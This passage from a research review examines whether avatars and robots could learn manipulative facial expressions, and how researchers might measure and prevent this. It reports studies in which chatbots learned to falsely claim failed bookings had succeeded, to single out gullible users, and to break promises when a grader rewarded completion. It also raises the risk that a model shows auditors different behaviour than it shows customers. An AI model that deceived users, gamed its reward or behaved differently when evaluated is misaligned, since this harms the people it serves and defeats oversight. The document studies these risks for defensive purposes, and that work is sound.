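These systems are meant to produce expressions that people like, but an earlier tool was designed directly for persuasion. *Be Persuasive! Automatic Transformation of Virtual Agent's Head and Facial Behavior* (Cherni, Bertrand and Ochs, 2024) describes a tool that takes a video of someone speaking neutrally and produces an avatar that moves more persuasively. The paper presents it as a step towards a virtual agent that encourages older people to exercise.

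The researchers started with 1,000 online film reviews that American workers had rated for persuasiveness. They trained classifiers to find which features distinguished the persuasive reviewers. Facial movements alone predicted the ratings fairly well, but head movements alone did no better than guessing. The researchers then averaged the movements in the persuasive clips and used the average to reshape the neutral speaker's movements. The altered avatars smiled more and moved their eyebrows and heads more.

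When 89 people watched silent clips, they rated the altered avatar's persuasiveness at 2.43 out of 5, compared with 2.18 for the unaltered one and 1.93 for one with random movements added. Even the altered avatar's rating was below the middle of the scale, and its advantage came from only one of the two sentences the speakers had recorded. For the other sentence, women rated the altered and unaltered versions almost the same (2.37 and 2.32), and men found the altered one less persuasive (1.98 compared with 2.33).

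This is weak evidence that the method works, and Cherni and colleagues did not test whether anyone changed their mind or exercised more. But the tool shows that developers can explicitly aim for persuasiveness when generating facial expressions. It works the same way whether or not the speaker is right, so it would add the same smiles to a scam as to sound medical advice.

### How manipulation could emerge without a plan

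A developer might instead reward an agent for what users do. If an operator rewards a shopping avatar for sales, training will strengthen a hurt look that makes hesitating customers slightly more likely to buy, just as it will strengthen a clearer explanation of the product. The reward is the same whether customers buy because they learned something useful or because they felt guilty.

Training can strengthen the hurt look only if the avatar sometimes produces it by chance, the look increases sales, and nothing else in the training penalises it enough to cancel the gain. The reward must also be used to train the part of the system that controls the face. In a pipeline, a developer might use sales data to train only the language model, which would leave the animation module unchanged. In a single model that generates speech and picture together, the same reward could change both.

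An avatar rewarded for longer sessions could learn an adoring gaze if affection keeps people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the text conversations of people who had used chatbots heavily. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is only a correlation, since people who are enjoying a conversation may both flirt more and stay longer.

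User ratings have a similar weakness, because people may rate an agent highly for agreeing with them. An agent could also keep learning about one person after release. Andriella and colleagues distinguish robots that adjust to the immediate situation, for example by speaking quietly in a quiet room, from personalised robots that adapt to an individual. A personalised agent could learn that one user gives in when it shows disappointment and another when it offers praise.

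Researchers have already used people's engagement as a reward for nonverbal behaviour. Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents*, trained an agent to decide when to laugh. They used 151 recorded dialogues between pairs of actors, treating one actor as the agent and the other as the user. Forty times a second, the agent takes in the last second of the user's speech and either laughs or does not. Its reward depends on how often the two people make eye contact, take turns promptly, or respond with laughs, smiles, nods and head-shakes within a 15-second window.

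The researchers estimated from the recordings that this agent would produce more engagement than one trained by imitation, but they did not test it with live users. The reward rises when the agent's laugh makes the other person laugh, whether or not anything was funny, so it can reinforce insincere laughter. But the agent was unlikely to learn an elaborate strategy, because its training heavily discounted rewards more than a few seconds ahead.

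Hussain and colleagues also describe an earlier robot that adjusted its distance, speed and gaze according to how much people moved and how long they looked at it. *Learning on the Job* (2022) used a person's engagement as the reward for a robot to maximise. None of this work tested for manipulation, but it shows that an agent can learn nonverbal behaviour from people's reactions, which is one premise of the argument.

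### What happened with text models

The best evidence that manipulation can emerge this way comes from text. In an early demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

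In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of travelling. In another, users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs, and the chatbot learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from hints that they were gullible or dependent on it, and gave the others proper advice.

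Williams and colleagues also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

These users were language models, and the researchers decided what the users would reward. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to exploit a weakness in the feedback, but they do not measure how often real users have that weakness.

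El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used more ordinary rewards. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In each contest, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and the model then trained on the winner. This resembles how the listening face learned from its best response. GPT-4o checked how often the messages contained harmful content:

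| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

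Most rates rose, although the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou report the changes mainly as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. Qwen's misrepresentation of products, for instance, rose by 57%, but only from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches. The increases were also only weakly linked to success. This training barely improved Qwen's sales, while Llama sold noticeably more and misrepresented products at almost the same rate as before. The study supports the idea that rewarding popularity can make models less honest, but the effect was mostly small and one rate fell.

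A more capable model might go beyond picking up habits and work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

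The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. So as training went on, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it had learned would earn a reward.

An embodied agent built on such a model might look candid when it predicts that a rater will value candour, and eager when it predicts that it will be graded on sales. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can behave exactly as its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Good ratings for its expressions would then be weak evidence of how it would behave under a different incentive.

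### Has anyone shown this with faces?

Nobody appears to have shown that an embodied agent learned manipulative expressions because of its reward. To show this, researchers would need to train an agent's facial expressions on sales, session length or user ratings, and then check whether those expressions worsen people's decisions. The work on listener faces tested whether viewers liked the result, and the work on laughter estimated engagement from recordings.

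The effect could be weaker for faces than for text. A chatbot can raise its rating by falsely claiming that a booking succeeded, and no facial expression conveys anything so specific. Expressions also had small or uncertain effects in many of the experiments on avatars and robots, so the reward would provide only a weak training signal. An avatar trained to sell might mostly learn to talk differently. But a company with millions of conversations can detect a weak signal, and training can reinforce both what an avatar says and the expressions it shows.

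### Would raters reject a false face?

The main objection to the emergence argument is that people dislike expressions that look false, so preference training should remove them. There is some evidence for this. In one clip from Chen and colleagues, the speaker mentions people who were not sober. A rival method gave the listener a misplaced smile, while the preference-trained face looked serious and attentive. Chen and colleagues say that preference training avoids the general bias towards positive expressions common in models trained only by imitation. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their training suppressed unnatural and excessive movement without making the face static. Raters in both studies would probably give a fixed, insincere smile a low score.

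Unlike users, raters have nothing to buy and no relationship with the agent, so they might find an adoring gaze embarrassing where a lonely user would enjoy it. Training on raters' judgements is therefore less likely to teach an agent manipulative expressions than training on users' reactions.

Raters can penalise only expressions that look false to them. Preference training could teach a system the gradual timing that made animated smiles seem trustworthy in the experiment by Krumhuber and colleagues. It would then remove unconvincing smiles and keep convincing ones, whether or not they were honest. Raters who see short, separate clips would also miss a pattern across many conversations, such as an avatar that looks hurt only when people try to cancel.

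An operator who trains the system on sales loses even this limited check. Customers who see through a hurt look may leave, which counts against using it, but those who give in and buy count as successes.

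## How could nonverbal manipulation be measured?

Several tests measure manipulation through text, but apparently none measure whether an avatar has learned manipulative facial expressions. The most thorough text tests are nine experiments that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India make decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. They measured separately how often the model, Gemini 3 Pro, used manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy).

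### Google DeepMind's experiments with text

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. About a third talked to a steered model, which was told to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to an unsteered model, which had the same kind of hidden goal but was not told to use those tactics and was told not to invent facts or deceive people. The rest, the control group, read cards that favoured one side.

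In the investment experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one while the model argued for one of them. They could then stake a small bonus on their split. In the health experiments they could spend part of a bonus on a trial of a supplement, and in the policy experiments they could donate some of it to a campaign group. People could also commit without paying, for instance by signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser.

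To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the steered model's replies and 8.8% of the unsteered model's. So a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulative tactics, even in a model instructed not to deceive.

The steered model used these tactics more than three times as often as the unsteered model, but it was not consistently more effective. In the policy experiments, the two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome. In finance, the steered model strengthened people's existing views more often, but it was no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake the bonus. In health, it reversed more views than the unsteered model, which strengthened existing views less often than the cards did.

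People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective.

A test of an avatar has to measure both its sad looks and their effects on users, because a regulator can't judge the harm from a count of sad looks, and a developer can't tell from a rise in sales whether sad looks caused it. The test should also include an agent with no hidden goal, which the DeepMind experiments lacked. Their control group read cards, so a difference between the model and the cards could come from the model's goal or from having a conversation.

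An agent without a goal can still shift people's opinions, so it isn't a neutral baseline. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some talked to a version that had no instructions to take a side, and it still moved their opinions in a pro-feminist direction. The researchers could detect this because another group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

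### What existing benchmarks leave out

The benchmark *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) tested 13 language models on 1,000 invented situations, such as a pensioner choosing between savings products. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and an AI judge scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies.

They also changed the assistant's goal. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had instructions to push a particular option or keep the user talking, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 on a ten-point scale, and its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36. When it had instructions to respect the user's autonomy, the same scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. GPT-5.4's use of the most harmful strategies did not change in either case. Models therefore differ in how sensitive they are to the operator's goal, and a result for one avatar would be weak evidence about another.

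In these simulations, higher manipulation scores correlated strongly with lower user resistance (a correlation of −0.89). DeepMind's results with real people were much less consistent, so simulated users may give in when real people would not. Yue and colleagues tested only text and left tone of voice and visual cues to future work.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing faces in *UUBench*. They played 216 video clips of people talking to nine avatar systems and had an AI judge score the replies from −3 to 3. One system, Emma, had the best overall score for how natural, appropriate and humanlike its replies were (2.03). But all nine scored between −0.35 and −0.02 for responding to what the person's face, gaze, head movements or gestures conveyed.

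This benchmark rewards an avatar for noticing that someone is upset but does not measure what the avatar does with that knowledge, so a system that used a customer's distress to sell them something might score well. The researchers have also not yet checked the judge against human ratings. Still, the low scores suggest that current avatars make little use of the user's face. For that reason alone, an experiment on today's systems might find that adapting to the user's face has no effect.

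### Swapping the operator's goal

An investigator could measure an agent's propensity to manipulate nonverbally by keeping the words and the user the same, changing only the operator's goal, and comparing the agent's expressions. Researchers have tried parts of this test separately.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a travel chatbot steers people towards trips that pay it commission. A simulated traveller considered the same trip twice, once with a message from a chatbot that knew about its commission and once with a plain list of facts. One simulated traveller's acceptance rate was 7.69 percentage points higher with the chatbot's message. For a second, based on a different model, the rate was 3.50 points higher, which was not statistically significant in the main sample of 143 pairs.

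Liu chose trips where the traveller was already close to changing its mind, so the effect on ordinary bookings would probably be smaller. A sales message also differs from a list of facts in tone as well as goal, because even an honest salesperson writes more invitingly than someone listing facts. In a stricter test, the same chatbot would write both messages, and the only difference would be whether it earns a commission.

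A virtual human's face can change while its words stay the same. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) asked a language model to choose facial action units, gaze and other behaviour for a line of dialogue. Given only the line, the model tended to choose behaviour that matched it. Given the social situation as well, it could make a character say "I am happy for you" while her body conveyed something else, and observers noticed the intended change in attitude. The researchers varied the relationship between the characters, but an operator could add a sales target to the prompt in the same way.

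A goal-swap test for a shopping avatar could start with video recordings of a few hundred people listening to the same sales script. The investigator plays each recording to the avatar twice, telling it in one run that a certain product pays a commission and in the other that nothing does. The avatar speaks the same script both times. For each recording *u*, let *s*(*u*, *g*) be the share of turns about the product in which the avatar smiles when its goal is *g*. The effect of the commission is then the average over all recordings of

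*s*(*u*, commission) − *s*(*u*, no commission).

Generated faces vary from run to run, so the investigator should repeat each condition to measure how much the smiling changes by chance. The investigator should also vary which product carries the commission. Otherwise, if an avatar always smiles at a funny-looking toy, the commission could appear to be the cause.

Researchers could code other behavior besides smiles. Action units would show whether the avatar raises its cheeks or lowers its brows, and how strongly. Gaze targets would show how long it looks at the customer, at each product and at the cancel button. Timing would show whether a smile begins before or after the price, and how gradually it spreads. A simple count of smiles would miss an avatar that smiles equally often in both conditions but moves its smiles to the moment when the customer decides.

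Keeping the words fixed is easy in a pipeline, but a model that generates speech and picture together might choose different words when its goal changes. Its developer might be able to supply the speech and let the model generate only the picture. An outside investigator without that access would have to collect many conversations and compare turns whose words happen to match.

The method also depends on how the agent acquired its goal. An investigator can change a goal that an operator wrote into the prompt, but if the agent acquired the goal in training, a new prompt may make no difference, and the developer would have to train two copies with different rewards. An advanced model might also recognise the test and show an auditor different facial expressions from those customers see, a risk that the o3 experiments suggested.

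### Replaying the same words with different faces

A goal-swap test can show that a commission changes an avatar's facial expressions, but not that those changes affect anyone's decision. To measure that effect, researchers would randomly assign people to watch an avatar speak the same words with different expressions. One group would see expressions that respond to them as they listen, another would see a neutral face, and a third would see expressions the avatar had generated for a different listener at the same points in the script.

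| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Adaptive face and neutral face | The whole effect of an expressive face that responds to the listener |
| Adaptive face and another listener's face | The effect of fitting the expressions to this particular person |
| Another listener's face and neutral face | The effect of expressions that are not a response to this person |
| Adaptive face with a commission and without one | The effect of the operator's goal |

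Bailenson and Yee used the same idea when they replayed one student's head movements to another. The borrowed face smiles and nods about as much as the adaptive one, so a difference in their effects must come from how well the expressions fit the viewer. The adaptive face could be especially persuasive, or the borrowed face may put people off, for example by smiling while the viewer is frowning. Comparing the borrowed face with the neutral one would help distinguish these explanations.

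The neutral face used for comparison must still blink and move its lips. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed people an avatar that gestured while its face was moving, frozen, blurred or masked. People found the frozen face less humanlike than the blurred or masked ones, and thought the gestures fitted the speech better when the face moved. A frozen face would therefore be as poor a comparison as the motionless partners in many mimicry experiments.

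One experiment shows why tests of nonverbal manipulation need to keep the agent's words fixed. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued aloud with a chatbot that had no visible body. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

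But the chatbot that received the data also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and the instructions, 15.1% with the instructions alone and 2.8% with the data alone. The main experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole adaptive system, but not which part of it persuaded people.

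An avatar with a fixed script will also seem odd if it ignores real customers when they interrupt or ask questions. Researchers could let people converse freely until the recommendation, then have every version of the avatar deliver the same thirty seconds of speech. This would make the recommendations comparable, but it would miss any influence the face had during the free conversation, unless researchers also randomised the face shown then.

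### From influence to manipulation

The commission face was manipulative only if it worsened people's judgement, which their choices alone can't show. A shopping experiment with text chatbots offers several ways to investigate this.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when a search engine ranked sponsored books higher, 26.8% when a chatbot listed them first, and 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to promote them. Warning people and labelling the promoted books reduced the last figure only to 55.5%, which was not a significant change.

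Few people noticed the promotion. In the group that used the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported any bias, and those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, only 14.6% reported bias, although it still led 40.7% of people to a sponsored book.

In an experiment on faces, researchers could start with an open question about what influenced the participant's choice, then ask about the avatar's behaviour, and only then mention smiles. Asking about smiles first might lead people to remember ones they had never noticed. Researchers could also show two short clips and ask which face the participant had seen. Participants who saw the neutral face should answer the same questions, because some will report a suspicious smile that never happened.

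People can notice a cue without approving of its influence. Salvi and colleagues let people swap their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the groups that talked to a persuasive chatbot, about a third of people kept their book at first. That share fell by about five percentage points after the reveal, which was roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most of the others kept their book again, perhaps because they liked it or because people tend to defend decisions they have already made.

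For an avatar, the researchers could replay the moment of the recommendation, explain that the commission had changed the avatar's face, and let people choose again at no cost. They should do the same with people who saw the neutral face, because learning about a sponsor may put people off a purchase whatever the avatar did. Only a larger change in choices among those who saw the commission face would suggest that the smile had influenced them.

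A more direct test would give people a task with a known better answer. Researchers could ask each participant to buy a vacuum cleaner for a home with three dogs, and randomly choose which of two machines pays the agent a commission. If the agent's facial expressions draw people to the sponsored machine even when it can't pick up dog hair, they have made people's decisions worse by a standard those people accepted at the start, whether or not they noticed the influence or regret the choice.

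### A worked example

A goal-swap test might find that an avatar smiles in 40% of its turns about a product when there is no commission, and in 65% when there is one. If each turn were independent, about 59 turns in each condition would be enough to detect that difference reliably. Turns in the same conversation resemble one another, so a real test would need more, but software can produce thousands overnight.

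Next, researchers show people the two faces speaking the same words. Half of those who see the avatar without a commission choose the product, compared with 58% of those who see the avatar with one. To detect a real difference of this size, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.58. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which limits how often chance alone would produce a positive result. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so four out of five such experiments would detect the effect. This comparison therefore needs about 605 people per group, or 1,210 in total. Adding a neutral-face group and a borrowed-face group would double the total. If the true difference were only four percentage points, each group would need about 2,445 people.

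Experiments on nonverbal and bodily signals are usually far smaller:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Hidden data on heart rate and pupils | 24, each in every condition |
| Du and colleagues, first experiment | An avatar's face | 131, about 33 per face |
| Frantzi and colleagues | A spoken AI's stance | 616 across four groups |
| Salvi and colleagues | How a chatbot or search engine promoted books | 2,012, about 400 per group |
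| Akbulut and colleagues | A chatbot's instructions | 10,101, about 370 per condition in each experiment |

With 33 people per group, the experiment in the example would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting the eight-point effect. It could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to at least about 81%. Even groups as large as those in Salvi's experiment would be somewhat too small. A null result from a typical avatar study is therefore weak evidence that a face has no effect on choices. A positive result may exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large difference would reach significance.

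*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its main experiment, with 36 people, an authoritative synthetic voice raised the selection of a product from 2.9% to 61.7%. Tone of voice may well matter, but an effect that large needs a bigger replication before anyone uses it to plan a study of faces.

Small studies can be more informative when each person experiences several conditions, as in Wei's, because each person's responses can then be compared with one another. If everyone in the example shopped twice, once with each face, and 30% of them made different choices about the sponsored product, about 365 people in total would be enough. However, someone who notices the smiling in the first session may be on guard in the second.

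Many companies already compare versions of a product on random groups of customers, but Liu points out that these tests measure only whether a version sells.

### How accurately can anyone read the face?

The goal-swap test depends on coding an avatar's expressions correctly. With a three-dimensional avatar or a robot, the developer can often read the movements directly from the animation values or motor commands. A photorealistic avatar may exist only as video, which people or software have to interpret.

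Emotion-recognition software makes errors that depend on whose face it is reading. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, who studies information systems, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition programs. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. An auditor who used such a program to compare Emma with a white avatar could find a difference in hostility that comes only from the software's errors.

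The goal-swap test is less exposed to this problem because it compares an avatar with itself. If the software always reads a certain face as slightly angry, it will do so with and without the commission, and the error will largely cancel out. Random mistakes don't cancel out and can make the commission's effect look smaller than it is. If the software detects 80% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10% of turns without one, true smile rates of 40% and 65% would be measured as 38% and 55.5%, reducing the apparent effect from 25 percentage points to 17.5.

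A low frame rate can also miss brief signals. In UUBench, an AI model described the avatars from about six frames per second, or one every 167 milliseconds. That is enough to capture a broad smile, but a brief glance at the more expensive product might appear in only one frame or none. Coding every frame would take longer and cost more, though an investigator could do this only for the seconds around a price or a decision.

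People can agree on how a face moved and still disagree about what it meant. In 2009 Rachael Jack and colleagues found that East Asian observers confused fear with surprise, and disgust with anger, more often than Western observers did. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concluded that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A label like "guilt-inducing look" therefore contains a judgement that other coders, or people from other cultures, may not share.

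Agreement between coders can also look better than it is. Frantzi and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human coders on about 92% of labels in the test transcripts. But the judge found flattery and similar accommodation in nearly every conversation, and two coders who both say yes almost every time will often agree by chance. The judge also read only transcripts, so it could not have detected a warm or mocking tone of voice.

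A safer method is to code movements first, without telling the coders which runs involved a commission, and to study meaning separately. The best evidence of what a smile meant to customers is what they believed after seeing it, for example that the avatar recommended the product or would be disappointed if they refused. Researchers should measure those beliefs in each country where the operator uses the avatar. In the DeepMind experiments, which used only text, people's responses differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States.

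### Slow effects and real harm

A test limited to a single session will miss some kinds of influence. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) argues that harm from humanlike AI can develop through trust and attachment over a long relationship, while existing safeguards mostly examine one reply at a time. For example, an AI companion's adoring gaze might have no effect on the first evening but make it hard for the user to leave after three months.

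Effects can also fade over time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects they measured on opinions and donations shrank or disappeared within months. Researchers would need to follow the same people over weeks, randomly assigning some of them to an agent with a less expressive face throughout. Many participants will drop out, and if the most annoyed or most attached leave first, the remaining groups will no longer be comparable.

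Researchers cannot ethically recreate the most serious cases, for example by persuading a real patient to stop taking medicine to find out whether a worried face makes persuasion easier. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds, supplements and charities, kept the stakes to a few dollars, and told participants the truth afterwards in a compulsory debriefing. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o model, quoted by Willison (2024), describes a 2024 voice experiment with more than 3,800 people. At the end, participants heard recordings arguing for the opposing side, to limit any lasting effect on their opinions.

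These precautions make the results harder to apply to large decisions. Someone may follow a smiling avatar's advice when a dollar is at stake and ignore it when choosing a mortgage. The avatar could also have more influence outside the experiment, because some real customers are lonely, frightened or in debt, unlike the participants.

Researchers could run a low-stakes test of whether an avatar's sad face pressures people to stay in a conversation. They could offer participants a bonus of a few cents for ending the conversation by a certain time, then have the avatar look either sad or neutral as they reach for the button to leave. The pressure the sad face exerts could be measured by how many more people stay and lose the bonus when they see it than when they see the neutral face.

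## How could embodied agents be trained and designed not to manipulate?

Nobody appears to have tested a way of stopping an embodied agent from manipulating people with its face, gaze or gestures. Researchers have tried several remedies on text chatbots, mostly with other language models playing the users. Developers of animated faces have shown that they can use ratings to change how a face behaves. We don't yet know whether the remedies for text would work on a face.

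Even a result for text may not carry over from one task to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading language models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including negotiations. A model's rank for manipulation in one setting barely predicted its rank in another (the average correlation was 0.055). A model's incentives and its instructions about honesty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. Telling an avatar to be honest might therefore do more to stop it from making false promises than from feigning confidence.

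### Rewarding honest expressions

The preference training described earlier scores a face for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. In the invented insurance example, those scores favoured an eager face over a hesitant one, although the system was unsure which policy to recommend. The simplest remedy is to add honesty as a fifth score:

| Face | Empathy | Appropriateness | Engagement | Naturalness | Honesty | Mean |
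|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and eager | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Hesitant | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

With equal weights the hesitant face now wins, and training makes that face more likely. The margin is thin, since the two faces would tie if raters gave the eager one 2 for honesty. Honesty must also carry more than about 16% of the total weight to change the outcome in this example. At 10%, with the rest shared equally, the eager face still wins by 4.15 to 3.88. A developer could avoid this trade-off by discarding every face that scores below 3 for honesty and comparing only the others, so that charm could not make up for a false impression.

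Raters also need an honest expression to choose from. In Chen and colleagues' method, they compare four generated responses with the recorded human one. If all five look eager, the model can't learn to show hesitation from the ratings.

Someone watching a clip can't score the system's honesty alone, because they don't know how reliable it is. Its developer can measure that by asking it questions with known answers. Suppose it picks the better insurance policy 60% of the time. Viewers watch its avatar recommend a policy with an eager face and with a hesitant one, both without sound, and guess how sure the adviser is. If they guess 90% for the eager face and 60% for the hesitant one, the eager face overstates the system's reliability by 30 points and the hesitant face matches it. The developer can turn that gap into a score without asking anyone to judge honesty. An avatar that always looked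 doubtful would also lose marks, because it would often be more reliable than it looked.

Feelings can't be checked this way, because no available test shows whether an avatar that looks concerned is concerned. A reviewer can instead compare the look with the agent's conduct, and give the agent a low score if the avatar then recommends a loan that is worse for the customer and better for the lender. This is slower and more expensive than having a crowd watch short clips, because the reviewers must know what the alternatives were and who was paying.

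Chen and colleagues had raters judge expressions on a generic digital head, because people tend to confuse a realistic or appealing face with a good expression. Honesty scores collected that way might not hold for a face like Emma's. An honesty score would also miss the sales robot's glance at the more expensive vacuum cleaner, since a glance can distract a shopper without conveying anything false.

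The users most at risk may also dislike honest expressions of doubt. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined which features of a chatbot's replies earned rewards from simulated users who could be swayed into rewarding harmful answers. Hedging lowered the reward from users who wanted encouragement, and expressions of caution lowered it on political questions. If an operator trained an avatar on both honesty scores and users' ratings, these users' ratings would penalize the doubt that the honesty scores rewarded.

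### Asking for ratings later

People often rate a conversation before they know how it turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of the chatbot Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or steering their actions, got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, and those users often expressed regret. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so the data can't show whether the same users would have preferred a better answer.

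Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of collecting the rating after the outcome. In their main setting, a chatbot helps a simulated customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every feature of each product, while the customer has to ask. The researchers scored the result as −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked what they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

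In one version, customers rated the chatbot immediately. Their satisfaction rose during training, but their average result fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In the other version, customers rated the chatbot after learning whether the product met their requirement, and satisfaction and results rose together. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three available had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them had it, while the one trained on later ratings said that none did.

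A second language model simulated the outcome, so nobody had to wait for a real delivery. Liang and colleagues stress that this simulation must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A chatbot can make a customer expect too much, but it gains nothing by doing so if it can't influence the outcome. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and the simulated customers were language models too, but a study with real people also found better results and higher satisfaction when ratings came later.

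One of their training methods was direct preference optimisation, which Chen and colleagues also used for the listening face, so a developer could combine the two approaches. Raters would watch the avatar recommend an insurance policy and score its expression only after learning whether the policy later paid a claim. They should see many simulated outcomes for each recommendation. Otherwise they would give a justified look of confidence a low score whenever a sound recommendation turned out badly by chance.

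Later ratings would work less well for cues that people never connect to the outcome. A customer soon discovers that a television isn't 8K, but may never realize that a glance drew their attention away from a better model. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had kept their book made the same choice again after learning that it was sponsored, so hindsight doesn't reliably produce regret. A user who has grown attached to a companion over three months may also rate its adoring gaze more highly at the end than at the beginning.

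### Keeping the goal from the face

Another option is to prevent the expression policy from receiving the information it would need to manipulate anyone. The language model might know that one vacuum cleaner pays a commission, but the software that chooses smiles and glances would receive only the words and the state of the conversation. In symbols,

p(face | words, goal) = p(face | words).

Once the words are fixed, the operator's goal makes no difference to the face.

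Evidence from text suggests why withholding an agent's goal from its expression policy could help. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer users or make them more dependent, the model turned to emotional control more than to open attacks on their reasoning. A face is well suited to emotional control, so giving the goal to an expression policy may be more dangerous than using it to write a sales script. When GPT-5.4 received the same instructions, simulated users did not become less resistant to it, so a well-trained model may need this protection less.

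The agent's goal can still affect its facial expressions through the words it chooses. If the language model calls the sponsored machine a wonderful choice and its rival perfectly adequate, an expression policy trained to match faces to words will smile at the first and not at the second. The goal-swap test with a fixed script would not reveal this, because an expression policy without access to the goal passes that test by design. An investigator would also have to let the agent choose its own words and compare how much it smiles when describing each product.

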